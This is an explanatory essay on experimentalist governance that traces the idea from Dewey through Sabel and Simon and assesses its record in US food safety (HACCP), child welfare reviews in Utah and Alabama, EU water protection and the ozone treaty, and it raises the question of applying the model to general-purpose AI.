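# Can experimentalist governance manage general-purpose AI whose risks cross domains?

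## What is experimentalist governance and how does it work?

Experimentalist governance is a way of organising regulation and public services. A central body and a number of local units agree on broad goals, the local units choose their own means of reaching them, and all of them revise the means and the goals after comparing results. The central body, or centre, can be a national government, a regulatory agency or the head office of a large organisation. A local unit, such as a state, a school district or a factory, can write and apply its own rules under the shared goals, on condition that it reports its actions and their results and defends its choices to others who do comparable work. Governments have used versions of the approach in food safety, environmental protection, child welfare and nuclear power, mostly since the 1990s.

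### The trouble with rules written in advance

A regulator who writes a detailed rule ahead of time assumes that somebody already knows what works and that it works in roughly the same way everywhere. Uncertainty undermines the first assumption. Kessler and Sabel (2021), in *The Uncertain Future of Administrative Law*, define uncertainty as the inability to foresee the future well enough to assign probabilities to it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but nobody has such records for a product that did not exist last year. Even the aim of a rule may be unclear under uncertainty, because people find out what they want from it partly by trying to achieve it.

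Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, use construction safety as one example of how fixed rules tend to go out of date. Advocates for workers ask for rules that would eliminate the risk of falls. Builders reply that a worker tethered tightly enough to be perfectly safe cannot build anything. The two sides settle on a list of compulsory equipment, and because agreeing took so much effort, hardly anyone reopens it. The list stays in force long after building methods have changed.

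Local differences also cause problems. In another of Dorf and Sabel's examples, a bus service can run frequently and on time but still be of little use if its timetable does not fit the hours when people in the neighbourhood travel. The riders know those hours better than the transport department does. But Dorf and Sabel also reject leaving each place to govern itself, because places are not unique and a town working alone will miss solutions that a similar town has already found.

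### From Dewey to a model of administration

The approach takes its name from the political philosophy of the American pragmatist John Dewey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes his 1927 book *The Public and Its Problems* as a defence of participatory democracy against sceptics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann. In the book's last chapter, *The Problem of Method*, Dewey proposed that people treat policies as "working hypotheses, not as programs to be rigidly adhered to and executed". He mainly meant that people should observe closely what a policy does and stay ready to change it, not that they should run laboratory-style experiments. Experimentalist governance therefore does not depend on control groups or random assignment, although Dorf and Sabel see room for both. Later experimentalists like to quote the same chapter's remark that the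 person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, though Dewey added that an expert shoemaker may still be the best judge of the remedy.

Dewey left few concrete examples outside education. Sabel and Simon (2017) point out in *Democratic Experimentalism* that, for decades, readers could not see how rules could stay open to constant reassessment and still give a large society enough stability. Most people assumed that organisations were either markets, which run on prices, or bureaucracies, which run on stable rules set from the top. A third kind appeared in manufacturing. At Toyota, staff stop the production line when they find a defect and restart it only after diagnosing and fixing the underlying cause.

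Dorf and Sabel asked what government would look like if it borrowed certain practices from firms. One was benchmarking, the systematic comparison of one's own methods with better ones elsewhere. Another was having separate teams redesign parts of a product at the same time, each adjusting to the others' proposals. Firms that work this way also supervise one another, because the information they exchange to improve a design will expose a partner who is failing or cheating. Dorf and Sabel call this "learning by monitoring". It addresses the worry about giving local governments discretion, since they can learn from the same reports that hold them accountable. In their scheme, the US Congress would authorise and fund local experiments, provided that local governments declared their goals, proposed measures of progress and kept refining those measures together.

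*Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* (Sabel and Simon, 2011) set aside most of the constitutional theory and presented experimentalism as a general model of administration, with a centre, local units and a four-step cycle.

### The four-step cycle

The cycle begins with framework goals, which are broad aims such as "adequate education" or, in European water law, "good water status", with provisional measures of success. The centre sets these goals in consultation with local units and outside groups with a stake in the result, and a statute, agency decision or court order gives them legal force. The goals are deliberately broad so that local units can choose how to meet them. Dorf and Sabel argue that if Congress wants safer roads, it should let each local government choose between driver education, safety devices and other means, as long as that government gives reasons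 and exposes its results to comparison. Congress should not prescribe a higher drinking age, they say, because that would presume an answer.

Local units then pursue the goals as they see fit. The centre grants this discretion openly, unlike the discretion that police officers and welfare caseworkers have always exercised out of their superiors' sight.

In return, each unit reports regularly on its performance, and peer reviewers compare its results with those of units that tried something else. According to Sabel and Simon, a unit must describe and explain what it did and show that it considered alternatives. It must also show progress by some measure that both it and its reviewers accept or, failing that, show that it is changing its approach in a plausible way. The centre makes the comparison possible by finding units in similar circumstances, getting them to agree on measures and circulating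 the results.

Finally, the centre and the local units revise the goals, measures and decision procedures in response to the reviews, and the cycle starts again. Cycles can be nested. For example, a school district is both a local unit of its state and the centre for its own schools.

Comparison works mainly by removing excuses. Suppose officials tell residents that their town's prison cannot offer more rehabilitation because it needs discipline. That excuse fails once residents learn that a comparable town's prison has both. For Dorf and Sabel, such comparisons need only reveal a gap large enough to start a local argument about why others are doing better. They do not expect the comparisons to yield recipes that anyone can copy, and people can improve crude early measures in later rounds.

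### Four working practices

The cycle describes the relation between the centre and local units. In their 2017 essay, Sabel and Simon add four practices that keep the learning going from day to day. They took these practices from firms and agencies that had moved away from conventional bureaucracy.

One is a different attitude to rules. Staff work under detailed rules but have instructions to depart from a rule when following it would defeat its purpose. They must flag the departure in a way that triggers a review, and if the reviewers uphold it, they rewrite the rule. European officials know this duty as "comply or explain". In an ordinary bureaucracy, superiors either punish a departure or, where they cannot enforce the rule consistently, ignore it, and the rule does not improve. But the duties to plan, monitor and report stay mandatory, and often so does some minimum level of performance.

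Provisional rules are already common in the United States. Kessler and Sabel cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo that agencies there publish at least twenty times as many pages of guidance, which they can revise easily, as of formal regulations. But Parrillo also found that officials know firms will treat guidance as binding, so they can use it to impose what is effectively a permanent rule without going through the procedure for making one.

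Root-cause analysis investigates unexpected events, such as a sudden death in a hospital or a near miss between two aircraft. Investigators assume that the immediate cause is probably not the underlying one, and keep asking why until they find a flaw in the design of the system. They are looking for limits in the plan itself, which may exist even if everybody followed it faithfully.

In peer review here, unlike the refereeing of academic papers, a practitioner explains a particular piece of work to others who do comparable work, and they question her and judge it. Sabel and Simon go further here than Dewey did with his shoemaker example. They presume that people on the front line know things about solutions, as well as problems, that nobody higher up knows, and so should have a formal part in rewriting the rules.

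Performance measures track whether units follow the rules and whether the rules achieve their purpose. The measures can also be revised, partly because people learn to game them, as teachers do when they teach to the test.

All four practices are common in modern management, and Sabel and Simon concede that organisations often adopt them badly. If nobody seriously intends to change anything, the result is paperwork and meetings. Staff experience the system as surveillance when managers set the measures alone and use them to punish. Even a well-run system will annoy some good professionals, who now have to explain what they used to do by intuition.

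### A bakery changes a rule

An invented case shows how the steps and practices fit together. A regional food authority oversees 300 bakeries. The authority, the bakers and a patients' group have agreed on a framework goal, that nobody should eat an allergen missing from the label. They have also agreed on a provisional measure, the share of supposedly nut-free loaves in which laboratory tests find traces of nut. One of the common rules requires a bakery to wash its production line with water after every nut product.

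At one bakery, the water turns flour under the conveyor belt into a paste that traps hazelnut crumbs. The manager decides to vacuum and scrape the line without water. She then runs a batch of plain dough through it to pick up any remaining residue and throws the batch away. The same day, she tells the authority which rule she has set aside and why. She adds that she considered buying a new conveyor, which costs too much, and making nut products on a separate day, which her orders do not allow.

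Her notice triggers a review. Two bakers from other firms and an official from the authority come to watch a changeover and go through the test results. Traces of nut were found in 4 per cent of plain loaves under the wet wash and 1 per cent under the dry method, so the reviewers are inclined to uphold the departure. Then a test finds hazelnut in a sliced loaf from a line that the crew had cleaned exactly as planned. The immediate cause is a dirty slicer. The reviewers ask why it was dirty and learn that two production lines share it, and that it is on neither crew's cleaning list because each list covers only that crew's own line.

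The authority compares this with other bakeries' reports. Forty have the same type of conveyor and equally poor results with water, and several also share slicers between lines. After consulting the bakers and the patients' group, the authority replaces the rule for all 300 bakeries. Those with that conveyor must now clean it dry and discard the first batch, while the rest continue washing. Every bakery must add shared equipment to a named crew's list. A bakery may still depart from the new rule if it reports doing so. The authority also changes the measure, because the laboratory had mostly tested unsliced loaves and so missed whatever the slicer added.

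Under a fixed rule, the manager would have had to either wash her line badly or quietly break the rule, and the other forty bakeries would have learned nothing from either choice.

### Penalties for staying out

The manager in this story volunteered the truth, but regulators can't count on everyone to do so. Experimentalist regimes therefore often contain a penalty default, a harsh outcome that applies if a unit refuses to take part or produces no acceptable plan. Sabel and Simon give the example of the US Endangered Species Act, which bars a landowner from building where endangered species live unless she concludes a habitat conservation plan with local stakeholders. The ban is meant to make negotiation more attractive than refusal, though few people would defend it as the best use of the land. The regulator can threaten it without knowing what a good plan would look like. Governments can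 also use money to encourage participation. The Obama administration's Race to the Top programme awarded large education grants to states partly for showing that they could plan, assess themselves and share information about their results.

Sabel and Simon resist the label "soft law", meaning guidelines and pledges that depend on social pressure, because experimentalist regimes can impose such sanctions. Schools, food processors and nuclear plants can all face closure under these regimes if they deliberately or persistently fall below the mandatory minimum. The penalties differ from ordinary enforcement in the behaviour they are meant to produce. Punishing every unintended harm gives firms a reason to hide information, so an experimentalist regulator is more likely to save heavy penalties for those that fail to make a plan, carry it out or report.

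That distinction is hard to maintain, because a firm that can lose its licence over persistently bad results has a motive to make them look better, however tolerant the regulator is of honest mistakes. Dorf and Sabel expect such obstruction but think it will fail in the long run, because the centre can publish the figures of units that cooperate, and the constituents of those that don't will start asking questions. Their argument assumes that at least a small group of units really want to learn, and they acknowledge that this assumption is crucial.

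### Fixed rules, tradable permits and the role of the centre

Sabel and Simon contrast their model with two alternatives. One is command-and-control regulation, in which an agency decides what conduct is best and orders everyone to adopt it. The US Clean Air Act, for example, has required polluters to match the best available technology for reducing emissions. The agency needs a great deal of technical knowledge to identify that technology, but firms hold most of this knowledge and have many reasons not to share it.

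Tradable permits avoid that difficulty. The regulator caps total emissions and issues permits up to the cap, and firms that can cut pollution cheaply sell their spare permits to firms that cannot. The method has worked for lead in petrol and for sulphur dioxide, where the harm tracks a measurable quantity. Food safety and the soundness of a bank have no such measure, so people have to interpret many small signs. Dorf and Sabel also object that permits discourage firms from sharing what they learn. A firm that has found a cheap way to cut emissions earns more from its permits the further its competitors lag behind, so it keeps the method to itself and society pays for the same discovery several times.

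Their alternative is a "rolling best-practice rule". In one version, the best method found so far becomes the standard that all producers must match within a grace period. In another, the regulator sets a floor based on the worst performers and raises it as they improve. An innovator then gains from disclosure, because its competitors must bear the cost of catching up.

Management-based regulation is closer to experimentalism. It makes each firm analyse its own hazards, write a plan, follow it and show that it works, as in food safety. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) contrast it with rules that prescribe a technology and rules that prescribe a result. They conclude that it ties regulator and firm together far more intricately than other kinds of regulation do, because the regulator has to intervene at several stages of production and "good management" is an ambiguous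 standard. Sabel and Simon count it as one form of experimentalism. But it is experimentalist only if somebody also compares the plans and revises the common rules, because plans that stay private give firms discretion without anyone learning from them.

For the same reason, "decentralisation" is a misleading word for the approach. Dorf and Sabel used it freely in 1998, and it was still first in the list of features in Sabel and Simon's 2011 article. By 2017 Sabel and Simon had decided that neither "decentralization" nor "bottom up" was accurate. The usual model of a decentralised system is a market, which has no centre, whereas an experimentalist regime cannot work without one. Its centre spends more effort on supporting and comparing than on giving orders.

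In 2011, Sabel and Simon based their case for experimentalist governance on the fit between its structure and the kind of problem it addresses. They did not claim that any of the regimes they described had proved superior to the alternatives, and they noted that in most cases experience was limited or had not been studied thoroughly.

### The question about general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many different products. The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. A hospital, a bank and a school may all deploy the same model. Responsibility is hard to divide between developers and deployers because a model that seems safe can become dangerous once someone connects it to unrestricted tools, purchasing systems or laboratory equipment, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.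 A cross-domain risk is one that no single sector regulator can both see and correct within its own remit.

Calls for experimentation are common in this field. *Global AI Governance* (2025) compares the views of a legal expert, an expert from a non-governmental organisation and an expert in human-computer interaction, and finds that all three favour it. They mean different things by it: new models of regulation, step-by-step policy adjustment, and audits and design work with users. These count as experimentalist governance only if a centre compares the results and local units answer to their peers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a general-purpose regime is unlikely at present because AI has too many uses and spreads too quickly to small actors. It therefore proposes governing only the most advanced systems.

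The bakery case relied on several conditions that AI does not meet. The local units were obvious, whereas for AI they might be sector regulators, states and countries, or the developers themselves. The authority had time to collect its reports before the ovens and conveyors changed. A cleaning mistake could hurt people, but it affected only one bakery, and the manager could correct it the next day. Kessler and Sabel observe that acting and learning go together most easily when information is readily available and decisions are reversible, but that in practice information is often hard to obtain and decisions can become urgent and irreversible. Can experimentalist governance manage general-purpose AI whose risks cross domains, and which decisions must someone make before they can learn from trial and error?

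## What did it achieve in food safety, child welfare and water protection?

The case for trying experimentalist governance on AI rests partly on its record in other fields. That record is easy to overstate because firms can write plans, reviewers can hold meetings and agencies can publish reports for years without anyone becoming healthier or safer. Sabel and Simon, writing in 2011, did not claim that any of the experimentalist regimes had proved better than the alternatives. Proving that would require measuring outcomes, such as infections, injuries to children or pollutants in a river, and comparing them with outcomes in similar plants, states or rivers under different rules in the same years. Researchers usually compare the same places before and after a reform, so they cannot easily separate its effects from those of other changes.

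### How a food plant writes its own rules

Food safety has the most outcome data of the three fields. Its main tool is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which NASA developed in the 1960s to keep astronauts' food safe, according to *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point*. HACCP focuses on preventing problems during production, whereas the conventional method was to test the finished food.

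In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry plants, phasing it in by 2000. The plants are the local units, and the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) is the centre. FSIS sets a limit on the share of samples that may contain Salmonella and leaves each plant to work out how to stay within it.

NACMCF's *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), written by an expert committee that advises US food agencies, explains the method using frozen cooked beef patties as an example. The plant first assembles a team, which should include people who work on the production line, because a plan written entirely by outsiders may contain errors and win little support from staff. The team describes the product and the people likely to eat it, draws a diagram of every production step, and walks through the plant to check the diagram.

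The team then does a hazard analysis. It lists everything at each step that might sicken or injure someone, and keeps the hazards that are reasonably likely to cause harm if nobody controls them. For beef patties, these include Salmonella and dangerous strains of E. coli in the raw meat. Two plants that make the same food can reach different answers, since metal fragments may be a serious risk in one plant but negligible in another with better maintenance.

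The team then looks for critical control points, the steps where control is essential to remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For the patties, that step is cooking. Each control point needs critical limits that separate safe operation from unsafe. The team in the example requires every patty to get the equivalent of 16 seconds at 155°F (68°C). One plant ensures this by setting the oven's temperature and humidity, the speed of the belt, and the thickness and composition of the patties. Another measures the temperature inside the patties as they leave the oven. Both plants meet the same goal, but an inspector would have to check different things in each.

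Staff monitor the limits continuously if they can. They seldom use laboratory tests for this, because the results arrive too late and a few samples can easily miss low levels of contamination. Dairies judge the safety of pasteurised milk by time and temperature for the same reasons. When a reading falls outside a limit, staff must find and correct the cause, decide what to do with the affected food, and record their actions.

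Finally, somebody has to verify that the plan is sound and that the staff are following it. Before the patty plant relies on its plan, experts examine the evidence that its cooking times kill the bacteria and that every patty in the oven gets the required heat. They check again if the equipment changes significantly or the system fails for no clear reason. The committee also recommends a full periodic review by an independent authority. The plant keeps records so that reviewers can see what happened on a given day.

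This covers much of the experimentalist cycle, but peer review is largely missing. The committee assigns verification to company staff, outside experts and regulators, but not to people from other plants. Whether plants learn from one another therefore depends on how FSIS compares their results and uses the comparison.

Congress extended the method in the 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act. Until then, as Sabel and Simon explain, US law required HACCP only for meat, poultry and a few other products. The Act covers nearly all food processors above a minimum size and makes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the centre that oversees them. Each processor must write a plan, show that it works and keep it up to date. The FDA must concentrate its inspections on the riskiest facilities, judging risk partly by the quality of a firm's plan and whether an accredited private auditor has certified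 the firm. Information about outcomes comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which analyses healthcare providers' reports of food-borne illness. Regulators use its findings to decide where to look.

### Cleaner chickens without a clear fall in illness

*The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point* points out that earlier evaluations of HACCP mostly examined how firms implemented it, including how much time they spent training staff. The best evidence on outcomes, rather than activity, concerns Salmonella in American chicken.

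USDA researchers compared the years before and after the 1996 HACCP rule and estimated that it had prevented about 190,000 cases of Salmonella poisoning from chicken by 2000, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012). The NCC Washington Report (2012), an industry newsletter, links the estimate to a 56 per cent fall in the share of contaminated chicken carcasses between 1995 and 2000. The share fell by only a further 13 per cent in the next seven years. If HACCP caused the decline, most of the benefit came as a single early gain, and a regime built for continuous improvement should have achieved more in the later years.

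Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, looked for the effect in hospital records. They found 27,790 admissions involving Salmonella among Americans aged 65 and over between 1991 and 2004. They expected the rate to fall faster after the start of 1997, when the first stage of the new regime began. Nationally, it kept falling at its earlier pace of between 4 and 5 per cent a year. But the decline stopped in the East South Central states, which include Alabama and Tennessee, and became much steeper on the Pacific coast. In the other seven regions, the change in trend was too small to distinguish from chance.

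Chui and colleagues warn that their data cannot show what would have happened without HACCP, since hospital admissions might have risen. Their method also has trouble detecting the effect of a rule introduced in stages, and chicken is only one source of Salmonella. Still, their figures cast doubt on the drop of 190,000 infections that USDA credited to HACCP. They put total US Salmonella infections at about 1.4 million a year, so that drop would be roughly a seventh. A decline of 4 to 5 per cent a year adds up to about a sixth over four years, so a drop of that size could have happened if the existing trend had continued.

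The evidence is better for what happened when FSIS began to rate individual plants and then to name the weaker ones. At first it published Salmonella results only for the industry as a whole, so a restaurant chain or supermarket that did no testing of its own could not tell which suppliers were clean. According to the USDA Economic Research Service (2017), FSIS raised the possibility of publishing results for individual plants in 2003, adopted a simple rating and warned the industry of new rules in 2006, and named the plants with mediocre or poor results on its website from 2008 to 2010.

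The share of chicken samples testing positive for Salmonella fell from its 2006 level by about 30 per cent by 2008 and about 60 per cent by 2010. In 2011, FSIS introduced a standard that allowed less than half as many positive samples as the 2005 standard. Tightening the standard in this way is close to Dorf and Sabel's rolling best-practice rule.

The odds that a plant with poor results would improve the following year were 49 to 1, and for a mediocre plant they were 7 to 1. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because plants tend to do better after an unusually bad year. The Economic Research Service acknowledges that its model left out two other possible causes, the standards that large customers imposed on their suppliers and changes in recall policy. All chicken plants came under the new policy together, so there was no comparable group outside it. Even the plants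 with good results, which FSIS did not name, were rated and could be named if their results slipped.

An earlier report from the USDA Economic Research Service estimated that managers' voluntary measures accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction in Salmonella-positive samples, and process regulations for about a third. That supports the experimentalist view that people inside a plant know things that a regulator doesn't. But the shares varied widely between plants. Process regulations accounted for at least half of the control in about a quarter of plants, and for all of it in some, where relying on the firm's initiative would have achieved nothing.

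The chicken results also fit poorly with Sabel and Simon's argument that food safety has no single measure for a regulator to target. The large improvement began after FSIS adopted a single numerical rating for each plant in 2006, two years before it started to name the weaker plants. But the rating counted all types of Salmonella together, so a plant's score could improve even if the remaining bacteria were the ones more likely to make people ill. Chui and colleagues cite evidence that infections with one type, Typhimurium, had fallen while those with the more common Enteritidis had risen.

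Publicity, or the prospect of it, also served as a penalty, since the threat of closure seems to have been weak. The Consumer Federation of America (2015), a consumer group, argued that a court case involving the company Supreme Beef had weakened FSIS's power to enforce its rules. In *Taking Salmonella Seriously* (2018), the group complained that FSIS did not shut down plants that failed the Salmonella standard. FSIS itself had defended naming them online because failure otherwise carried no "significant consequences". Publicity can push a plant to improve if its customers read the results and care about them, but it has little effect on a plant whose customers buy on price.

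Recorded infection rates have not fallen much since then. CDC's *FoodNet 2023 Preliminary Data* covers eight pathogens in an area with almost 54 million people. Compared with 2016–2018, infection rates had risen for five of them and stayed about the same for the other three, including Salmonella. Rates for four pathogens were above the national targets for 2030. Part of the rise may be due to faster laboratory tests that detect infections previously missed, but CDC notes that for some pathogens the increase seems larger than the new tests can explain.

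More recent national counts look better. CDC's *Nationally Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions, United States* (2026) lists 62,693 reported cases of salmonellosis for 2025, down 10 per cent from 69,705 the year before. The figures are provisional and cover a single year's change, so they can't establish a trend.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the Food Safety Modernization Act, and some of the remaining illness comes from foods for which HACCP is poorly suited. According to Food Safety Magazine, three Salmonella outbreaks from cucumbers and jalapeños caused 754 illnesses in 2024, about five times as many as the next food category among multistate outbreaks solved that year. People usually eat cucumbers raw, so a firm that packs them has no cooking step to use as a critical control point and relies heavily on the farm to prevent contamination.

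Regulators at the centre have also lost some of their ability to find out whether plants' safety plans prevent illness. *CDC Slashes FoodNet Surveillance From Eight Foodborne Pathogens to Two* (Henderson, 2025) reports that CDC cut FoodNet's coverage in July 2025 for lack of money. FoodNet still tracks Salmonella and one group of E. coli, but no longer tracks Listeria, Campylobacter or the other four pathogens. Plants will still write and update plans to control all eight.

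### Examining child welfare case by case

Child welfare is harder to measure than contamination because every case is different, and a child who seems safe today may not be safe next year. In the United States, state agencies investigate abuse and neglect and decide whether a child should stay at home, go to foster care or be adopted. By the mid-2000s, agencies in at least thirty states had admitted to breaking the law on a large scale or been found by a court to have done so. *Legal Accountability in the Service-Based Welfare State* (Noonan, Sabel and Simon, 2008) describes two common remedies that disappointed and a different one that emerged in Alabama and Utah.

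Courts at first tried to control child welfare agencies through detailed orders. A 1983 Missouri order specified twelve hours of initial training for foster parents, two days for the staff who licensed them, and deadlines for visits and decisions. Later orders put more weight on targets. New Jersey's 2004 plan contained 240 enforceable requirements and 98 benchmarks. When the first monitoring report showed that the state was missing most of its requirements, officials couldn't tell where to start. Utah's original order required the agency to arrange a mental health assessment for every child. This turned out to be pointless for infants, but changing the requirement took a long time. After four years, Utah had increased both its funding and its number of caseworkers by more than 50 per cent but had made almost no progress on most of the order's measures.

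Alabama settled a child welfare lawsuit in 1992 with an order that listed principles instead of prescribing each step. One principle was to adapt services to families rather than make families fit the available services. Utah later moved in the same direction. It called its basic norms guidelines, and a caseworker could make an exception even to the few categorical ones if she documented her reasons. In each state, the child welfare agency acted as the centre and its county or regional offices were the local units. A federal court and the monitor it appointed supervised both. Local offices gained control of money so that they could buy services that were not on a standard list.

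Alabama also introduced the reform gradually, aiming to convert about a seventh of its counties each year. Counties competed to go first by showing that they had strong leaders and worked well with schools and community groups. The winners received extra money, staff and expert help, and exemptions from rules that got in their way. Later counties could copy what the early ones had worked out. But this design makes the reform's effect harder to measure, because the counties that went first were the ones most likely to do well under any system.

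The main innovation was the Quality Service Review, in which reviewers examine a sample of cases in depth. They judge whether each child's plan makes sense for that child, whereas an ordinary audit checks whether the file contains an up-to-date plan. Utah sampled 72 of about 1,500 cases in Salt Lake City each year and 24 in each of its four other regions. Alabama sampled between 12 and 68 per county, depending on size. The samples were random but balanced by age, sex and whether the child was living at home.

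Two reviewers spend about two days on each case. At least one must be experienced, and under court supervision one was often the monitor or the monitor's agent. They read the file, then interview the child, the family, any foster carers, the professionals involved and others such as teachers. They score the case from 1 to 6 on 21 indicators, where 4 is the minimum acceptable score. Eleven indicators describe how the child and family are doing, including safety, health, stability and progress at school. The others describe the agency's work, such as its assessment of the family's needs and its readiness to change a plan that isn't working. A case cannot pass on the child's status if the child is not safe, whatever its other scores.

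The reviewers then defend their scores to the other pairs. In one meeting, two reviewers praised a team that had taught school staff how to restrain a large autistic teenager when he became agitated. Staff had recently restrained him five times. Another reviewer, experienced with older autistic children, asked why the boy had fewer outbursts at home, where he spent more time with a carer who had less formal training. Perhaps the school was restraining him too readily, or doing something that upset him. The team had not looked into either possibility, so the reviewers lowered its score, although a desk audit would have found that the staff were trained and the plan was complete.

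Discussions like this also clarified vague standards. Early on, Utah's reviewers had to decide whether a father's violence towards a mother counted as a threat to the child. They soon agreed to presume that it did if the child saw it or knew about it.

Sometimes the reviews changed statewide policy. Utah's analysts noticed that children in foster care with relatives were doing worse than other foster children. Further reviews showed that officials had been too quick to prefer relatives and had given them too little training and support, assuming they needed no more help than parents. The agency changed its training and guidelines, and its director said that results improved noticeably. In Utah's Western region, children receiving help at home scored below foster children for several years. After the region retrained staff on these cases, the gap disappeared in the 2006 review.

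Noonan and colleagues give five years of scores for Utah's Northern region. These are the first and last years:

| Share of sampled cases rated acceptable | 2003 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's overall performance | 58% | 96% |
| Assessment of needs | 42% | 79% |
| Long-term view of the case | 25% | 92% |
| Child's prospects of a permanent home | 42% | 88% |
| Stability of the child's situation | 79% | 83% |
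| Child's safety | 100% | 100% |
| Child's overall status | 100% | 100% |

The agency's work improved greatly by its reviewers' standards, but the children's overall status had no room to improve because every sampled child already passed in 2003. The main gain for children was in their prospects of a permanent home. This is a judgement about the future, and the table does not show how many children later found one. The sample was also small, at 24 cases, so a single case moves a score by about four percentage points.

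Alabama's results were less even. The parties had agreed that 85 per cent of reviewed cases in each county should be acceptable. All 67 counties reached that level at least once, but some slipped back, and three of the ten counties in the monitor's last review fell short. The worst problems were in Jefferson County, which includes Birmingham and has a fifth of the state's cases. Reviewers there rated the agency's performance adequate in only 57 per cent of cases. Almost a third of frontline posts had changed hands in a year, and the share of children who had been in care for thirteen months or more had risen from 46 to 65 per cent. Yet the same reviewers rated the children's status adequate in 97 per cent of cases. Either the children were doing well despite the agency's problems, or the standard for adequate status was too low.

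The federal court ended its supervision of Alabama's child welfare agency in January 2007 despite the agency's failures. For each failure, the court asked whether there was a good explanation and whether the agency had found the problem itself and begun a plausible remedy. When more children entered care, for example, the agency pointed to a methamphetamine epidemic that accounted for up to 70 per cent of new cases in some counties, and it had started working with the police. The court was judging the agency's ability to correct itself more than its results. Noonan and colleagues find that approach reasonable but call the decision debatable, because the court passed over Jefferson County's problems and said little about who would hold the agency to account afterwards.

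Utah's plaintiffs and officials agreed in May 2007 to end supervision in phases. The state promised to keep the reviews and the new way of working through at least 2010, publish the results online and let outside committee members serve as reviewers. By then, eleven states besides Alabama had used the Quality Service Review in child welfare.

Noonan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. They had served as reviewers in Utah themselves, and they say they have only "impressionistic evidence" that the model improves performance. The scores don't account for the difficulty of cases. An agency that takes in children even when the danger is slight will find it easier to reunite families than one that steps in only when the danger is obvious. The scores also don't show how children fare years later. The federal government runs its own reviews, but at the time it did not publish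 the results in a form that let people compare states.

The closest available comparison is between Utah under its detailed order and Utah under the replacement. Large increases in money and staff achieved little under the first, and the scores rose under the second, so it is harder to credit the improvement to resources alone. New Jersey rewrote its order along partly similar lines in 2006, and later monitoring reports found substantial improvement there too. But both states changed their leadership as well as their rules. Utah's shift began when Richard Anderson, a senior official with ideas of his own, started working with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and New Jersey's followed negotiations with a new governor's administration.

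### Europe's water plans and Irish dairy farms

Protecting water needs more coordination than overseeing a meat plant or a child's case, because a river can cross several countries and collect waste from thousands of properties. The EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000 sets the broad goal of good water status. The EU is the centre, with the European Commission organising the reviews, and the member states and their regional and local authorities are the local units.

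EU law had earlier tended to impose largely uniform rules on every country. In water protection, countries now decide how to reach the goal and write a management plan for each river basin. They monitor the condition of the water, report to the Commission and exchange information with other countries, which can criticise their efforts. Countries revise their plans every six years, and Sabel and Simon note that such directives also provide for periodic revision of the goals and measures themselves.

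Uniform rules work poorly for farm run-off. An inspector can trace pollution from a factory to a pipe and fine its owner. But fertiliser and manure wash into a stream from many fields, and the amount depends on soil, slope, weather and the timing of each farmer's work. A ban on spreading manure near water might greatly reduce pollution from one farm but have no effect on the next. Someone has to combine river measurements with knowledge of individual farms, which national officials seldom have.

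In a 2020 essay for Boston Review, Sabel and the political scientist David Victor counted the directive among the promising successes of experimentalism. They wrote that it had led to extensive experiments in governing river basins, which were making "tangible progress" on farm run-off by connecting national, regional and local decisions. The summary of *Fixing the Climate* (Sabel and Victor, 2022) goes further and refers to Europe's success in controlling water pollution. In an interview about the book (Barbera and Sabel, 2023), Sabel gives the clean-up of run-off from Irish dairy farms as an example of a local effort that is working.

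The essay mostly describes a change in how people make decisions. It gives no measurements of nitrogen, phosphorus or aquatic life, in Ireland or anywhere else. Better coordination between farmers and officials may well be necessary for cleaner rivers, but rivers can stay polluted despite it, because they respond slowly and a growing dairy herd can cancel out the benefit of more careful farming. Good evidence for the new approach would be a larger fall in pollution in the catchments that adopted it than in similar farming areas that did not.

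### The ozone treaty and its critics

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has the strongest claim to have solved its problem. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals in aerosol sprays, refrigerators, fire extinguishers, foams and solvents, and these chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Sabel and Victor credit the treaty with putting the world on the path to eliminating them.

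In Sabel and Victor's account, the local units were the firms that developed and tested substitutes and the national regulators who worked out how to use them safely. The centre was the regular meeting of the treaty's members, with its expert panels and committees. The members first agreed to halve their use of the most common ozone-depleting chemicals by 1998, before they knew how great the danger was, whether substitutes would arrive in time, or whether half was the right figure.

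Committees with members from industry, universities and government took charge of particular uses, such as refrigeration or solvents. They reviewed possible substitutes, followed pilot projects and judged when an alternative was ready for general use. If no substitute worked, they could extend a deadline or exempt an essential use. Asthma inhalers, for example, relied on the chemicals to propel the medicine. The committee consulted doctors, drug companies and manufacturers country by country, and once firms had invented safe alternatives, it gave notice of a ban on the old design.

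Poorer countries had more time to comply, and a fund financed by rich countries paid essentially all their costs, including training for regulators. Countries that refused to cooperate risked losing trade. Sabel says in the interview that China was divided over whether to join, partly because it had recently invested in factories that made the chemicals. It decided to join because it could not otherwise export refrigerators to rich countries.

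The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni, replying to Sabel and Victor in Boston Review, objects that the Montreal Protocol is a poor model for climate policy because the problem was unusually easy. A small number of manufacturers made CFCs for a limited range of goods, and the main producers could earn more from the replacements. She puts the value of CFC production at $2.2 billion in 1987, compared with $2.5 trillion in revenue for the oil and gas sector in 2019. Inflation explains little of this thousandfold difference. She also complains that Sabel and Victor's examples focus on companies and their regulators and give little attention to the people who live with the results.

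Sabel replies that the solution looks easy only in hindsight. Important parts of the chemistry were still unclear in the late 1980s, and experts expected to find substitutes for only about half of the harmful products, even with their best efforts. In his view, the committees made the problem manageable by bringing in people with practical knowledge of each use. He accepts that removing carbon from the economy is far more complex.

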